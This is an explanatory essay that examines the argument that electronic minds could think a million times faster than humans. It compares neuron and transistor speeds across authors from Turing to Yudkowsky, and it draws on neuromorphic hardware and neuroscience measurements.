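# The neuron-versus-transistor speed argument for minds a million times faster than ours

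## What does the argument say, and who has made it?

The neuron-versus-transistor speed argument is that a mind running on electronics could think enormously faster than a person because its components are so much faster. Nerve cells in the human brain signal at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second. Computer chips run through billions of cycles a second, and electronic signals move at a large fraction of the speed of light. A number of mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have made this argument, and the best-known figure is a million times faster. At that rate, a year of human thinking would take about 31 seconds.

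Transistors are much faster than neurons. It is much less clear whether this speed advantage carries over to minds, and writers who have used the comparison since 1950 have drawn quite different conclusions from it.

### Neurons, chips and two meanings of "fast"

A neuron, or nerve cell, has a cell body, short branches (dendrites) that receive signals, and an output fibre (the axon). The axon carries spikes, which are electrical pulses about a millisecond long. It ends at synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. Spikes arriving from other neurons push the cell towards a threshold. If enough arrive close together, the cell emits its own spike; otherwise their effect fades within a few milliseconds.

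After each spike, a neuron must recover briefly before it can fire again, which limits its firing rate, the number of spikes per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Macmillan's *Neural Communication*, a chapter of a psychology textbook, puts the limit at 100 or even 1,000 spikes a second. Conduction speed, the rate at which a spike moves along the axon, is also limited. Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath, myelin, which speeds up the spike by letting it hop between gaps in the sheath. Even so, the highest speed in mammals is about 120 metres a second, according to *Impulse conduction velocity, fastest known in the invertebrate (and vertebrate) system*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements. The same entry gives the overall record as about 210 metres a second, in a family of shrimps. Szymik's *Nervous Journey* gives a top speed of 150 metres a second for humans.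 The longest human neuron runs from the spinal cord to the toes, according to the American Museum of Natural History, a distance of about a metre. At 120 metres a second, a spike takes about 8 milliseconds to travel that far.

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A processor chip holds billions of transistors, kept in step by a clock whose beats are called clock cycles. At 2 gigahertz (GHz), or two billion cycles a second, each cycle lasts half a nanosecond. A signal usually passes through a chain of transistors in that time, so a single transistor switches even faster. One cycle is enough for a small piece of arithmetic or logic, while a neuron may combine thousands of inputs before it emits a spike. Many of the disputes about the argument arise from this difference in how much work a cycle and a spike represent.

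"Fast" can also mean two things for a computer, low latency or high throughput. Latency is the delay between asking for a result and getting it. Throughput is the total work done per second across all tasks. If a ferry takes an hour to cross a strait, adding a second ferry doubles the number of cars that cross per hour, but each crossing still takes an hour. Similarly, a computer with twice as many chips may do twice the work per second and still take just as long over a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. The length of the longest such chain of steps is the calculation's serial depth.

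The speed argument is about latency, while most published estimates of the brain's computing power are about throughput. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about both. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) multiplies 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal, which gives about 10¹⁷ operations a second. (The roboticist Hans Moravec, scaling up from the retina, had arrived at 10¹⁴.) That total doesn't show how long a single thought takes. The slow signaling rate of neurons contributes only a factor of 100, and nearly all the rest comes from the number of synapses working at once. Speed does affect throughput, though, because a brain that ran a million times faster would perform a million times more operations each second. On Bostrom's figure, a machine would need about 10²³ operations a second to run it at that pace.

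### The premises and the conclusion

Put in order, the argument has four premises:

1. Neurons switch slowly. Each emits at most some hundreds of spikes a second, so one stage of processing in the brain takes milliseconds.
2. Nerve signals travel slowly, at about 100 metres a second or less.
3. Electronic components beat neurons on both counts, by factors of a million or more.
4. A mind built of faster parts thinks proportionally faster.

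Conclusion: a mind running on electronics could think something like a million times faster than a human.

The first three premises are claims about measurements that anyone can check. The fourth is an inference from parts to a whole. It depends on the unstated assumptions that the fast part does the same job as the slow part it replaces, and that the parts never spend long waiting for something else.

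One formula makes the assumptions easier to see. Let the neural step be the time the brain takes for one stage of processing that the next stage must wait for. Let the machine step be the time a machine takes to do the work of one neural step, computing and moving data included. Then:

**speed-up factor = neural step ÷ machine step**

Dividing a neural step of 5 milliseconds by a machine step of 5 nanoseconds gives a factor of a million. With a machine step of 5 microseconds, the factor is a thousand. Every author in the history below supplies both times, usually without presenting them as a fraction. The machine time is often that of a single switch or clock cycle, which is right only if one cycle can do the work of one neural step.

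The conclusion is only that minds a million times faster than ours are possible. Someone can accept it and still think that nobody will ever build one, or that the first artificial minds will be slower than people.

### Turing and von Neumann

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the comparison in 1950, in the paper that introduced the Turing test. He wrote that the parts of computers that could be regarded as counterparts of nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, a modest ratio compared with a million.

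Turing used the ratio to judge whether engineers would have to speed up their machines before one could do well in the test. He thought they probably would not, since the factor of a thousand gave a "margin of safety" against losses of speed that could arise in many ways. He expected those losses to use up some or all of the factor, so a machine with parts a thousand times faster than neurons might only just keep up with a person. He drew no conclusion about fast minds. His use of the ratio is far more guarded than most later ones, because it treats the speed of the parts and the speed of the mind as separate quantities, with an unknown loss between them.

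The mathematician John von Neumann, whose scheme for keeping programs in a computer's memory became the standard design, worked out the comparison in detail in *The Computer & the Brain* (1958). He considered two ways to measure a neuron's reaction time. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the next neuron can produce its own spike within a few ten-thousandths of a second. But that neuron is then fatigued and needs about 15 milliseconds before it responds normally to a normal stimulus, though it will respond to an unusually strong one after about 5 milliseconds. Von Neumann preferred to include the full recovery time, reasoning that a component of a logical machine should be judged by how soon the machine can use it again, and he allowed for recovery in the electronic parts as well. He therefore compared roughly 10 milliseconds for the neuron with 0.1 to 1 microsecond for the vacuum tubes and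 transistors of the 1950s, which made the artificial parts 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

If von Neumann had used the shorter of the two times, the speed advantage would have been a factor of between a few hundred and a few thousand. The shorter time is arguably the right one for measuring latency, because in a chain of neurons where each fires once and passes the signal on, the signal doesn't have to wait for any of them to recover.

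Von Neumann then compared size and energy use, and neurons did better on both. A neuron took up about a ten-millionth of a cubic centimetre, while a transistor or tube, packed as tightly as engineers could then manage, took up 10 to 100 cubic centimetres. He put the brain's consumption at about 10 watts and its neurons at about 10 billion (the usual count is now closer to 100 billion), which makes a billionth of a watt per neuron, against a tenth of a watt for a transistor and 5 to 10 watts for a tube. On both measures, neurons had an advantage of around 100 million to a billion times. He divided this by the artificial components' advantage in speed and concluded that, for a given volume or power supply, neurons performed about 10,000 times more actions per second.

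Von Neumann reasoned that small, slow parts that use little energy suit a design with very many of them acting at once, while large, fast parts that use a lot of energy suit a design with fewer of them acting in sequence. He therefore expected an efficient brain to be highly parallel and an efficient computer to be more serial. Computer engineering has changed greatly since then, and the chips that run today's AI systems are massively parallel, but his reasoning about slow parts still explains why the brain is highly parallel.

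He also attached a caveat to his own arithmetic. Dividing one advantage by the other is meaningful only if parallel and serial work are freely interchangeable, which they are not. Some operations need the results of others, so a serial procedure may have no parallel version, or only one with a different logical organisation. Conversely, a machine that does one after another what a brain does all at once must store the intermediate results, and so needs more memory. This counts against a simple reading of the speed ratio. A computer that imitates a parallel brain with a few fast parts loses its speed advantage by performing simultaneous operations in sequence, and may end up no faster than the brain.

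### Three ways to reach a million

The American engineer Eric Drexler gave the figure of a million in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that popularised the idea of nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. Electronic switches are more than a million times faster than synapses, but a switch cannot act until its input arrives, so Drexler based his estimate on signal speed. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres a second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. He concluded that a brain-like electronic device would work about a million times faster than a brain.

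This is a better-constructed argument than a bare comparison of switches, because it looks for the bottleneck. It does depend on the size of the device, however. The time a signal takes is distance divided by speed, so the full million is available only to an electronic brain about as large as a biological one. Suppose the machine were 15 metres across, where a brain is about 15 centimetres. Its signals would have a hundred times as far to go, and the million would fall to ten thousand. (Drexler had a compact, water-cooled device in mind.)

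Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, reached the same number by considering heat. A reader quotes the reasoning in a comment on Yudkowsky's blog post *True Sources of Disagreement*. According to the quoted passage, a neuron gives off around a million times as much heat per synaptic operation as the laws of thermodynamics require for a one-bit operation at room temperature. If hardware could work at that minimum, it ought to be possible to run a brain a million times faster without making it hotter or using quantum computing. This argument compares a neuron with a physical limit rather than with a transistor, and the result is an upper bound that existing chips may fall far short of.

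*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter published in 2008 in a book on global catastrophes, imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than we do. The AI does a million weeks of thinking in each calendar week, which Yudkowsky counts as 19,500 years (the exact figure is closer to 19,200). It designs new molecules, orders them from laboratories by courier, and waits what feels like millennia for them to arrive. The chapter also quotes a warning that more speed gives a mind more of the thinking it can already do, which might not be much for a mind like a dog's. The warning comes from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

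A third way to get the million-fold figure is to count clock cycles per thought. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical brain-like design built from neuromorphic circuits, which are electronics designed to work as neurons do. The post estimates that such circuits could complete a thought in about a thousand cycles or fewer. At billions of cycles a second, that would be a million or more thoughts a second, and a subjective year would pass every thirty seconds.

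Doubts arose soon after these versions of the argument appeared. Another reader of Yudkowsky's blog post doubted the comparison of spike frequency with clock speed, because a neuron stores its memory locally, while a processor must fetch much of what it needs from outside the chip.

### Bostrom's two ratios

The figures people now quote most often come from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The research group AI Impacts reproduces the relevant pages in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, where speed is the subject of two entries in a longer list of advantages that digital minds would have.

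The first entry concerns switching speed. Biological neurons have a peak rate of about 200 Hz (a figure that is open to question), while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz, ten million times faster. Bostrom infers that whatever a brain does in under a second cannot involve much more than a hundred operations in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain must therefore do many things in parallel, and it is bad at calculations with a long chain of dependent steps, which many of the most useful algorithms in computer science require. So part of the benefit Bostrom describes is that a digital mind could add fast sequential processing to the pattern recognition that brains already do well, which is different from running the same mind faster.

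The second entry is signal speed. Axons carry spikes at 120 metres a second or less, while processor cores can communicate by light at 300 million metres a second, which is 2.5 million times the axons' top speed. Drexler used the equivalent ratio to estimate the limit on how fast a mind could be, and Bostrom uses it to estimate the limit on how large one could be. If any two parts of a system are to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a system with biological signals has to fit inside about a tenth of a cubic metre, whereas an electronic one could be as big as a dwarf planet. A mind can't have both advantages in full, because one spread over a thousand kilometres has a signal delay as long as a brain's and gains no speed from faster signals.

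Bostrom discusses fast minds directly elsewhere in the book, in a passage that the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes. The passage is about an emulation, a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its thinking. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are right, since four hours at 10,000 times human speed is about four and a half years without sleep, and a thousand years divided by a million is just under nine hours. Bostrom adds that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would watch a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours. That estimate is a little high, because a cup that falls one metre is in the air for less than half a second, or about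 75 minutes of the emulation's time.

In this passage, Bostrom supposes speedups of 10,000 and a million times to show what they would be like. He does not get either figure by dividing 2 GHz by 200 Hz.

### The 2025 version, and the arithmetic compared

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, they write, while even fast neurons spike only about a hundred times a second. That alone would give a factor of ten million. But they then suppose that it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one spike, which reduces the factor to 10,000, a hundredth of the earlier million.

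The book's website explains the allowance in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. The thousand refers to operations in sequence, each waiting for the one before, and the number of transistors working in parallel is unlimited. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a thousand sequential operations very generous. They say the comparison concerns how quickly the abstract work of human-style thinking could be done in principle, not what a full simulation of a biological neuron would take, and they use present-day transistors as a minimum for what physics allows. This is the only one of the published figures for fast minds that explicitly discounts for the difference between a switch and a neuron. Turing had the same discount in mind 75 years earlier but didn't specify its size.

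The table shows the ratios in comparable form, with rates converted into times where that makes sense. It omits Turing's ratio of a thousand because he gave no separate figures for the neuron and the machine, and Yudkowsky's heat-based estimate because it doesn't compare two speeds.

| Comparison | Biological side | Electronic side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron and vacuum tube or transistor (1958) | about 10 milliseconds | 0.1 to 1 microsecond | 10,000 to 100,000 |
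| Nerve signal and electronic signal (1986) | under 100 m/s | about 100 million m/s | 1 million |
| Neuron and processor clock (2014) | 5 milliseconds (200 Hz) | 0.5 nanoseconds (2 GHz) | 10 million |
| Axon and light (2014) | 120 m/s | 300 million m/s | 2.5 million |
| Spike and 1,000 operations in a row (2025) | 10 milliseconds (100 Hz) | 1 microsecond | 10,000 |
| Thought and 1,000 clock cycles | about 1 second (implied) | 1 microsecond | 1 million |

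These are different arguments, and some of their results are close mostly by coincidence. If transistors became ten times faster, the estimate based on switching speed would rise from ten million to a hundred million, but the estimate based on signal speed would stay at a million because signals can't travel faster than light.

The switching ratio grew between 1958 and 2014 almost entirely because electronics got faster. Von Neumann's figure for the neuron was about 10 milliseconds, and Bostrom's was 5. Von Neumann expected electronic components to reach one to ten nanoseconds within a decade. A one-nanosecond component would be ten million times faster than a neuron by his figure, which is the same ratio Bostrom gives.

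The 2025 figure is the same as the lower of von Neumann's two. Over those decades the time a machine takes for one basic step fell from about a microsecond to about a nanosecond, but Yudkowsky and Soares cancel that thousandfold gain by dividing by a thousand to allow for the complexity of a neuron. Their method would yield a million if the right allowance were ten, and a hundred if it were a hundred thousand.

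The last two rows both assume a machine step of one microsecond, which is a thousand cycles of one nanosecond each. Their results differ by a factor of a hundred because one compares that microsecond with a spike and the other with an entire thought. Bostrom estimates that a second of brain activity contains up to about a hundred sequential steps. A thousand cycles for a one-second thought therefore leaves only about ten cycles for each neural step, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares allow a thousand.

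## Why would faster parts make a faster mind?

The argument's fourth premise is that a mind built of faster parts thinks proportionally faster. This is exactly true of a copied brain that obeys the same equations as the original, with every process sped up by the same factor, k. The copy has the same thoughts in the same order, k times faster. Outside that case, the premise is doubtful, either because some process in the copy can't be sped up by k or because the mind isn't a copy.

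### Speeding up everything at once

One equation is enough to show why this works. Let x be a neuron's level of activity, and let it change over time t according to

**τ · dx/dt = −x(t) + w · f(x(t − d)) + I(t)**

The term −x makes activity fade, and the time constant τ sets how quickly. The term with w is the neuron's own earlier signal returning through a loop. The function f turns activity into output, d is the signal's travel time, and w is the strength of the connection. I is the input from outside. Modeling a brain would take billions of such equations, with neurons sending signals to one another, but a change of speed would affect all the equations in the same way.

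Now let y(t) = x(kt), which is the original's activity played back k times faster. Substituting this into the equation gives

**(τ/k) · dy/dt = −y(t) + w · f(y(t − d/k)) + I(kt)**

The equation has the same form as before. The time constant and delay are k times shorter and the input arrives k times faster, while w and f are unchanged. A machine with these changes therefore passes through every state of the original k times sooner, provided it starts in the same state, including any signals already in transit. Mathematically, k can be as large as we like.

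In a real brain, τ stands for many timescales. Charge leaks from a neuron in milliseconds, but synapses can strengthen over minutes and hormone levels drift over hours. An exact copy needs all of these timescales divided by k.

Engineers at Heidelberg University have built chips, called BrainScaleS, that use this kind of rescaling. The chips contain analog circuits that physically follow a neuron's equations rather than calculating the solutions. The time constant of such a circuit is its capacitance divided by its conductance. *An Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Hardware System Emulating NMDA- and Calcium-Based Non-Linear Dendrites* (2017) describes a version in which the designers scaled both to make every time constant 1,000 times shorter than in biology. Signals at the chip's synapses fade in about 2 microseconds.

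For a sped-up network to behave as the original did, its inputs must speed up too. *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity* points out that a network accelerated this much would sense and act on a scale of microseconds, which few robots can match. One research project built a small machine for it, with two actuators that move a light sensor over an illuminated surface. Stradmann and Schemmel (2024), in *Closing the loop*, used the chip to control a fast electric motor instead. A sped-up copy of a person would also need surroundings to match, most likely simulated ones. Without them it would still think k times faster, but its senses would show it a nearly motionless world, so it would not retrace the original's thoughts. Bostrom suggests that a fast mind might cope by being very tiny or by living in a virtual world, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group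 summary of one of his chapters.

### When one delay won't shrink

Suppose engineers can make the neurons a million times faster but can shorten the delays between them only a thousandfold. They could run the whole copy at a thousand times human speed, and it would still be exact. If they instead ran the neurons at a million times human speed, a delay of 1 millisecond in the brain would last 1 microsecond in the machine, which is as long for the copy as a second is for us. The copy would then follow a different equation from the brain and might behave quite differently.

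An exact copy can therefore speed up only as much as the necessary part that speeds up least.

The Heidelberg group's earlier BrainScaleS system ran about 10,000 times faster than biology, but a pulse took 120 nanoseconds to travel between nearby neurons and up to about 100 more to cross the silicon wafer. These delays were fixed. In *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms*, Petrovici, Vogginger and colleagues (2014) converted them to 1.2 to 2.2 milliseconds of the neurons' own time. They then simulated a model of memory in the cortex, replacing its original delays of 0.5 to 8 milliseconds with a uniform delay of 1.5 milliseconds. Signals that used to arrive at different times now arrived together. Excitatory neurons fired more often and tired sooner, so each memory pattern stayed active for less time. The changes were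 subtle and the network still worked, but it no longer matched the original model exactly.

In the group's later system, connected chips run 1,000 times faster than biology. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) reports that a spike takes 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to get from one chip to another. That is about a millisecond of the neurons' time, which most models can probably tolerate, and users can lower the speed-up for networks that can't. At a speed-up of a million, the same connection would impose a delay of about a second of the neurons' time. A faster link, tested in simulation in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (Heinemann and Schemmel, 2026), takes at least 16 nanoseconds per hop. At a million-fold speed-up, that would still be equivalent to at least 16 milliseconds, twice as long as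 the fastest spikes take to travel from the spinal cord to the toes.

Experiments on songbirds show something similar in living brains. Cooling a patch of brain tissue slows its neurons, so researchers can change the speed of one part without changing the rest. *A Hierarchical Neuronal Model for Generation and Online Recognition of Birdsongs* describes an experiment on two areas that birds use for singing, HVC and RA. Cooling HVC slowed the song at every time scale but left its acoustic structure intact. Cooling RA did not change the timing, although RA passes on the commands for the song. So a part can be necessary for a behaviour without setting its pace, at least over a modest range of speeds.

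The result was messier in canaries. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* (Goldin, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) reports the effects of cooling HVC in seven birds. Up to about 5 °C of cooling, the song stretched. Beyond that, some syllables broke into shorter ones. In one bird, a syllable lengthened from 807 to 896 milliseconds and then, with less than a degree of further cooling, broke into separate puffs of breath. Syllables broke in four of the seven birds, and in the other three HVC was never cooled by more than 5 °C.

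Goldin and colleagues attribute this to the bird's breathing circuit, which stayed warm and has its own rhythm. The circuit follows HVC's rhythm until the two differ too much, then jumps to a different pattern. For one syllable, the jump came when HVC's rhythm had slowed by roughly a third. The hardware examples involve thousandfold mismatches, so speeding up a whole brain unevenly could plausibly disrupt much more than a few details.

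### The working formula

Digital computers avoid part of this problem. A digital simulation calculates each state of the network from earlier ones, and its simulated clock moves forward only when the work is finished. If a message is late, the program waits, which slows the whole simulation but keeps the dynamics correct. BrainScaleS can't do this because its analog neurons run continuously and can't pause.

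A digital copy of a brain need not speed up every step by the same factor, as long as the whole sequence takes the right amount of time. Suppose a signal in the brain spends 4 milliseconds in an axon and 1 millisecond being processed by the next neuron. A copy running a thousand times faster has 5 microseconds for both steps. It might deliver the signal in 0.5 microseconds and spend the other 4.5 on computing. The computing would then be only about 220 times faster than the neuron's, but the copy would still run a thousand times faster overall.

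Brain simulators already exploit the delay before one neuron's spike affects another. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) explains that, because no spike can take effect until the network's shortest delay has passed, the computers sharing a simulation can work independently for that long and then exchange all their spikes at once. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also use the longer delays, in a simulation with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. The delays their program handles average 76 simulation steps and range from 1 to 354. It sends the urgent spikes first and uses any spare capacity to send others early, holding each one until its proper step. Compared with standard communication software, this improved the simulation's overall performance by 59 to 262 percent, partly because each processor had fewer irrelevant messages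 to sort through.

But this slack shrinks as the speed-up grows. If the shortest delay is 1 millisecond, a million-fold speed-up means each round of computing and exchanging spikes must finish within a nanosecond.

Now suppose a thought takes the brain n neural steps in a row. A digital copy goes through the same n steps, and for each one it has to compute a result and move the data. Dividing one total time by the other cancels the n and leaves the earlier formula, with the machine step split into its two parts:

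**speed-up factor = neural step ÷ (computing time + data-moving time)**

Adding the two times assumes that the machine does one task and then the other. If it can do both at once, the machine step may take only as long as the longer task, so the sum overestimates the step time by at most a factor of two.

With a neural step of 1 millisecond, a round number for illustration, three possible machine steps give very different minds:

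| Machine step | Speed-up factor | Time for a year of human thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 1,000,000 | about 31 seconds |
| 1 microsecond | 1,000 | about 9 hours |
| 100 microseconds | 10 | about 5 weeks |

A fast processor may also matter little under this formula. If computing takes 1 nanosecond and moving the data takes 999, the speed-up factor is 1,000. Making the computing instantaneous would raise the factor only to 1,001.

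A slow process that matters only occasionally slows a digital copy less, since the copy can pause for it. Suppose 99 percent of the steps run a million times faster than in the brain and the remaining 1 percent only a thousand times faster. The overall speed-up is then about 91,000, which is well above a thousand but only about a tenth of what it would be if every step ran a million times faster.

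### Minds that are not copies

The number of steps cancels only because a copy takes the same steps as the original. A mind that engineers design from scratch may need more or fewer steps in a row to reach the same conclusion. If each step is a million times faster than a brain's, a mind that needs a thousand times as many steps is a thousand times faster, and one that needs a tenth as many is ten million times faster. The ratio of its steps to a brain's will also differ from one kind of thought to another, so such a mind has no single speed-up factor.

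Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, finds it extremely plausible that a human-designed AI would at first use far more sequential steps than necessary. Better algorithms could then make it much faster on the same hardware. He also allows that the first advanced AI might think more slowly than people overall, though it should still be quick at arithmetic.

For a copied mind, a subjective second is the amount of thinking the original would do in a second. A newly designed mind has no original to define the unit. Observers can measure how long a mind takes to finish a task, but even for a copy, that differs from how much subjective time passes. Suppose a research project takes a person 50 days of thinking and 50 days of waiting for experiments. A copy running a million times faster would do the thinking in about four seconds but still wait 50 days for the experiments.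 That wait would feel like 137,000 years, and the copy would finish the project only twice as fast as the person.

Yudkowsky thinks that what separates the twenty-first century from the eleventh is mostly time, a resource he defines as "the ability for events to happen one after another". For example, nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody discovered electricity, however many people were working on it. Serial speed gives computers an enormous supply of time in this sense. By his estimate, one processor of 2013 could carry out about 10¹⁴ operations in sequence in a day. A brain that manages a hundred steps a second gets through about 10⁷.

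He also argues that extra time is worth more than extra people. He notes that Intel had not hired twice as many researchers to develop chips in half the time, presumably because most of its discoveries depended on earlier ones. Another reader of his draft pointed out that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of internet users in a game where about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. But Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions during the game, which weakens the evidence.

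A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and one described how each experiment on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, was much harder than the last. If they are right, the figures are weaker evidence about the value of time, because a fast mind would also run out of easy discoveries, though sooner, and then face the hard ones.

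One objection is that science needs instruments as well as thought. Yudkowsky concedes this for particle physics and for astronomy, where doubling everyone's speed of thought would do little because telescope time is limited. But most laboratories close at night, which suggests that the bottleneck is their researchers rather than their equipment. This is a good argument for a modest speed-up but not for a millionfold one, because a laboratory that never closed would get only two or three times as much use out of its equipment. Yudkowsky also replies that fast thinkers would work on building faster instruments, though he accepts that this could take a while.

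He expects extremely fast thinking to arrive at some point, because processors are already so fast at serial work. But he doubts that further gains in hardware speed will do much to drive an AI's self-improvement, and expects better algorithms to matter more.

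## How fast is a brain?

Any estimate of the speed-up factor needs a figure for how long a neural step takes. Bostrom bases his on a firing rate of 200 spikes a second, or one every 5 milliseconds. Firing rates are easy to compare with processor speeds because both are measured in hertz. But most neurons fire far less often than 200 times a second, and a neuron's firing rate does not measure how quickly it responds.

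### How often neurons fire

Spikes use a lot of energy, so the brain's energy supply limits how many it can produce. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, used this limit to estimate the average firing rate in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He started from measurements of how much glucose the cortex burns. Most of that energy keeps the cells alive and ready to fire, and only about 13 percent goes to spikes. A single spike uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, which supplies energy inside cells, and more than half of that goes to the spike's effects on the neurons that receive it. Dividing the energy available for spikes among 19 billion cortical neurons gives an average of 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, or about one every six seconds.

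Because several of the inputs are uncertain, Lennie repeated the calculation with fairly extreme values, all chosen to raise the rate, and still got only 0.94 spikes a second. By his main estimate, an average of 13 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole body normally does. The average rate therefore can't be anywhere near 200 Hz.

Direct recordings often give higher numbers. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* cites averages of about 4 spikes a second in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats, and 14 to 18 in a higher visual area of awake macaques. But electrodes find busy neurons more easily than quiet ones, and perhaps 90 percent of neurons fire too rarely for such experiments to detect. AI Impacts therefore divides the recorded rates by about ten, then combines the result with Lennie's to estimate an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second for the human brain. The correction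 is crude, but it brings the recordings roughly into line with Lennie's estimate. *Evaluating in-vivo spontaneous firing rate in the brain based on neuronal noise*, by Dvir, Guo and colleagues, gives an accepted mean of below 0.1 Hz for the bursts that neurons produce without outside stimulus.

Individual neurons can fire much faster for short periods. Lennie notes that some cortical neurons reach 100 spikes a second in monkeys performing a task, and certain inhibitory cells in the cortex can reach several hundred. After a spike begins, a neuron can't fire again for 1 to 2 milliseconds, and it takes 3 to 4 milliseconds to recover fully. AI Impacts infers from these times a maximum firing rate of 250 to 1,000 Hz. A few specialised cells in the cerebellum and in the pathway from the ear get close to 1,000 Hz in brief bursts.

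So 200 Hz is too low for the fastest neurons and about a thousand times too high for the average one. A 2 GHz processor is 2 million times faster than the fastest neurons and more than 12 billion times faster than Lennie's average. The second figure is absurd as an estimate of how much faster a mind could think, because it implies that the brain needs six seconds for a single step, and people can read a word aloud in about half a second.

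### Why a firing rate is not a clock rate

A processor's clock frequency limits how many consecutive steps it can take each second. The brain has no global clock. Groups of neurons fire in rhythm, and the rhythm can affect when a cell is most responsive, but a neuron can also fire out of step with it.

A neuron that fires once every six seconds may still respond within a few milliseconds when the right input arrives, just as a smoke alarm might go off once in ten years and still respond to smoke within seconds. Neurons that rarely fire can also send frequent signals as a group. If a thousand neurons each fire once a second at random moments, a cell connected to all of them receives a spike every millisecond on average.

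The timing of a single spike can also carry information, so the receiving neuron does not need to wait for several spikes and work out their rate. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, point out that one fibre of the optic nerve can signal the arrival of a visual feature with a precision of 1 millisecond. They estimate that a spike carries about 2 bits in many species and over a wide range of firing rates, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. When the brain does use rates, a step takes longer. At 100 Hz, for example, three spikes take 20 milliseconds to arrive.

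### The delays between one neuron and the next

A more direct way to find the neural step is to follow a signal and add up its delays. The spike lasts about a millisecond. At a typical synapse, the sending cell then releases a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell, which takes roughly another 0.5 to 1 millisecond.

Next, the receiving cell has to build up enough charge to fire. Its membrane time constant describes how quickly its voltage responds to a steady input. Textbook values for cortical cells at rest are around 10 to 20 milliseconds, but the constant gets shorter when the cell receives a lot of input. A strong burst can also bring a cell to threshold in a fraction of that time. Recovery time adds to the delay only if the same neuron has to fire again.

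The signal also has to travel. Textbook conduction speeds vary by a factor of more than a hundred:

| Type of fibre | Typical speed | Time to travel 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Axons without myelin, common in the cortex's local wiring | 0.5 to 2 m/s | 50 to 200 ms |
| Typical myelinated fibres of the corpus callosum, which joins the two hemispheres | 5 to 10 m/s | 10 to 20 ms |
| Fastest fibres in the peripheral nerves | 80 to 120 m/s | about 1 ms |

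The usually quoted speed of 100 to 120 metres a second is that of the thickest peripheral fibres, such as those that carry signals about muscle stretch to the spinal cord. Popular accounts often attribute it to the brain. ZME Science, for example, gives roughly 120 metres a second as the speed of impulses in the brain.

A path from one hemisphere to the other is about 10 centimetres long, so a signal typically takes 10 to 20 milliseconds to cross, and much longer on fibres without myelin. Most paths within a hemisphere are shorter. A spike travels a millimetre along an unmyelinated axon in about a millisecond, and 5 centimetres along a myelinated fibre in 5 to 10 milliseconds. The original delays in the memory model that Petrovici and colleagues simulated are in roughly the same range.

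Using the right speed, 10 metres a second, strengthens the case for fast minds, because Bostrom's ratio of 2.5 million between light and a spike becomes 30 million. It also undermines a parallel in Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency*. Cannell takes 1,000 Hz as the top firing rate and 100 metres a second as the top conduction speed, so a spike can travel 10 centimetres in the shortest interval between spikes. An electronic signal covers about the same distance in one clock cycle, and Cannell concludes that brains and computers are both built so that their fastest signals can cross them in about one cycle. At 10 metres a second, a spike travels only 1 centimetre in the shortest interval between spikes.

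### How many steps a thought takes

Another approach is to time a whole mental task and ask how many steps could fit into it. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made this argument in 1982, and it became known as the hundred-step rule. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) sets it out in full. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. Neurons take a few milliseconds to do anything, so the brain must solve these problems in about a hundred steps. The best AI programs of the time needed millions and were much less general. Feldman and colleagues concluded, as Bostrom later did, that the brain must work in parallel.

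An estimate of a brain's speed depends on what counts as a step. A course page from the University of Hong Kong gives the example of clicking a "print" button, which could count as one step or many, since the computer then has to print the document letter by letter. Similarly, a neuron's spike could count as one step, but a program that adds up the neuron's thousands of inputs one by one will need thousands of operations to match it.

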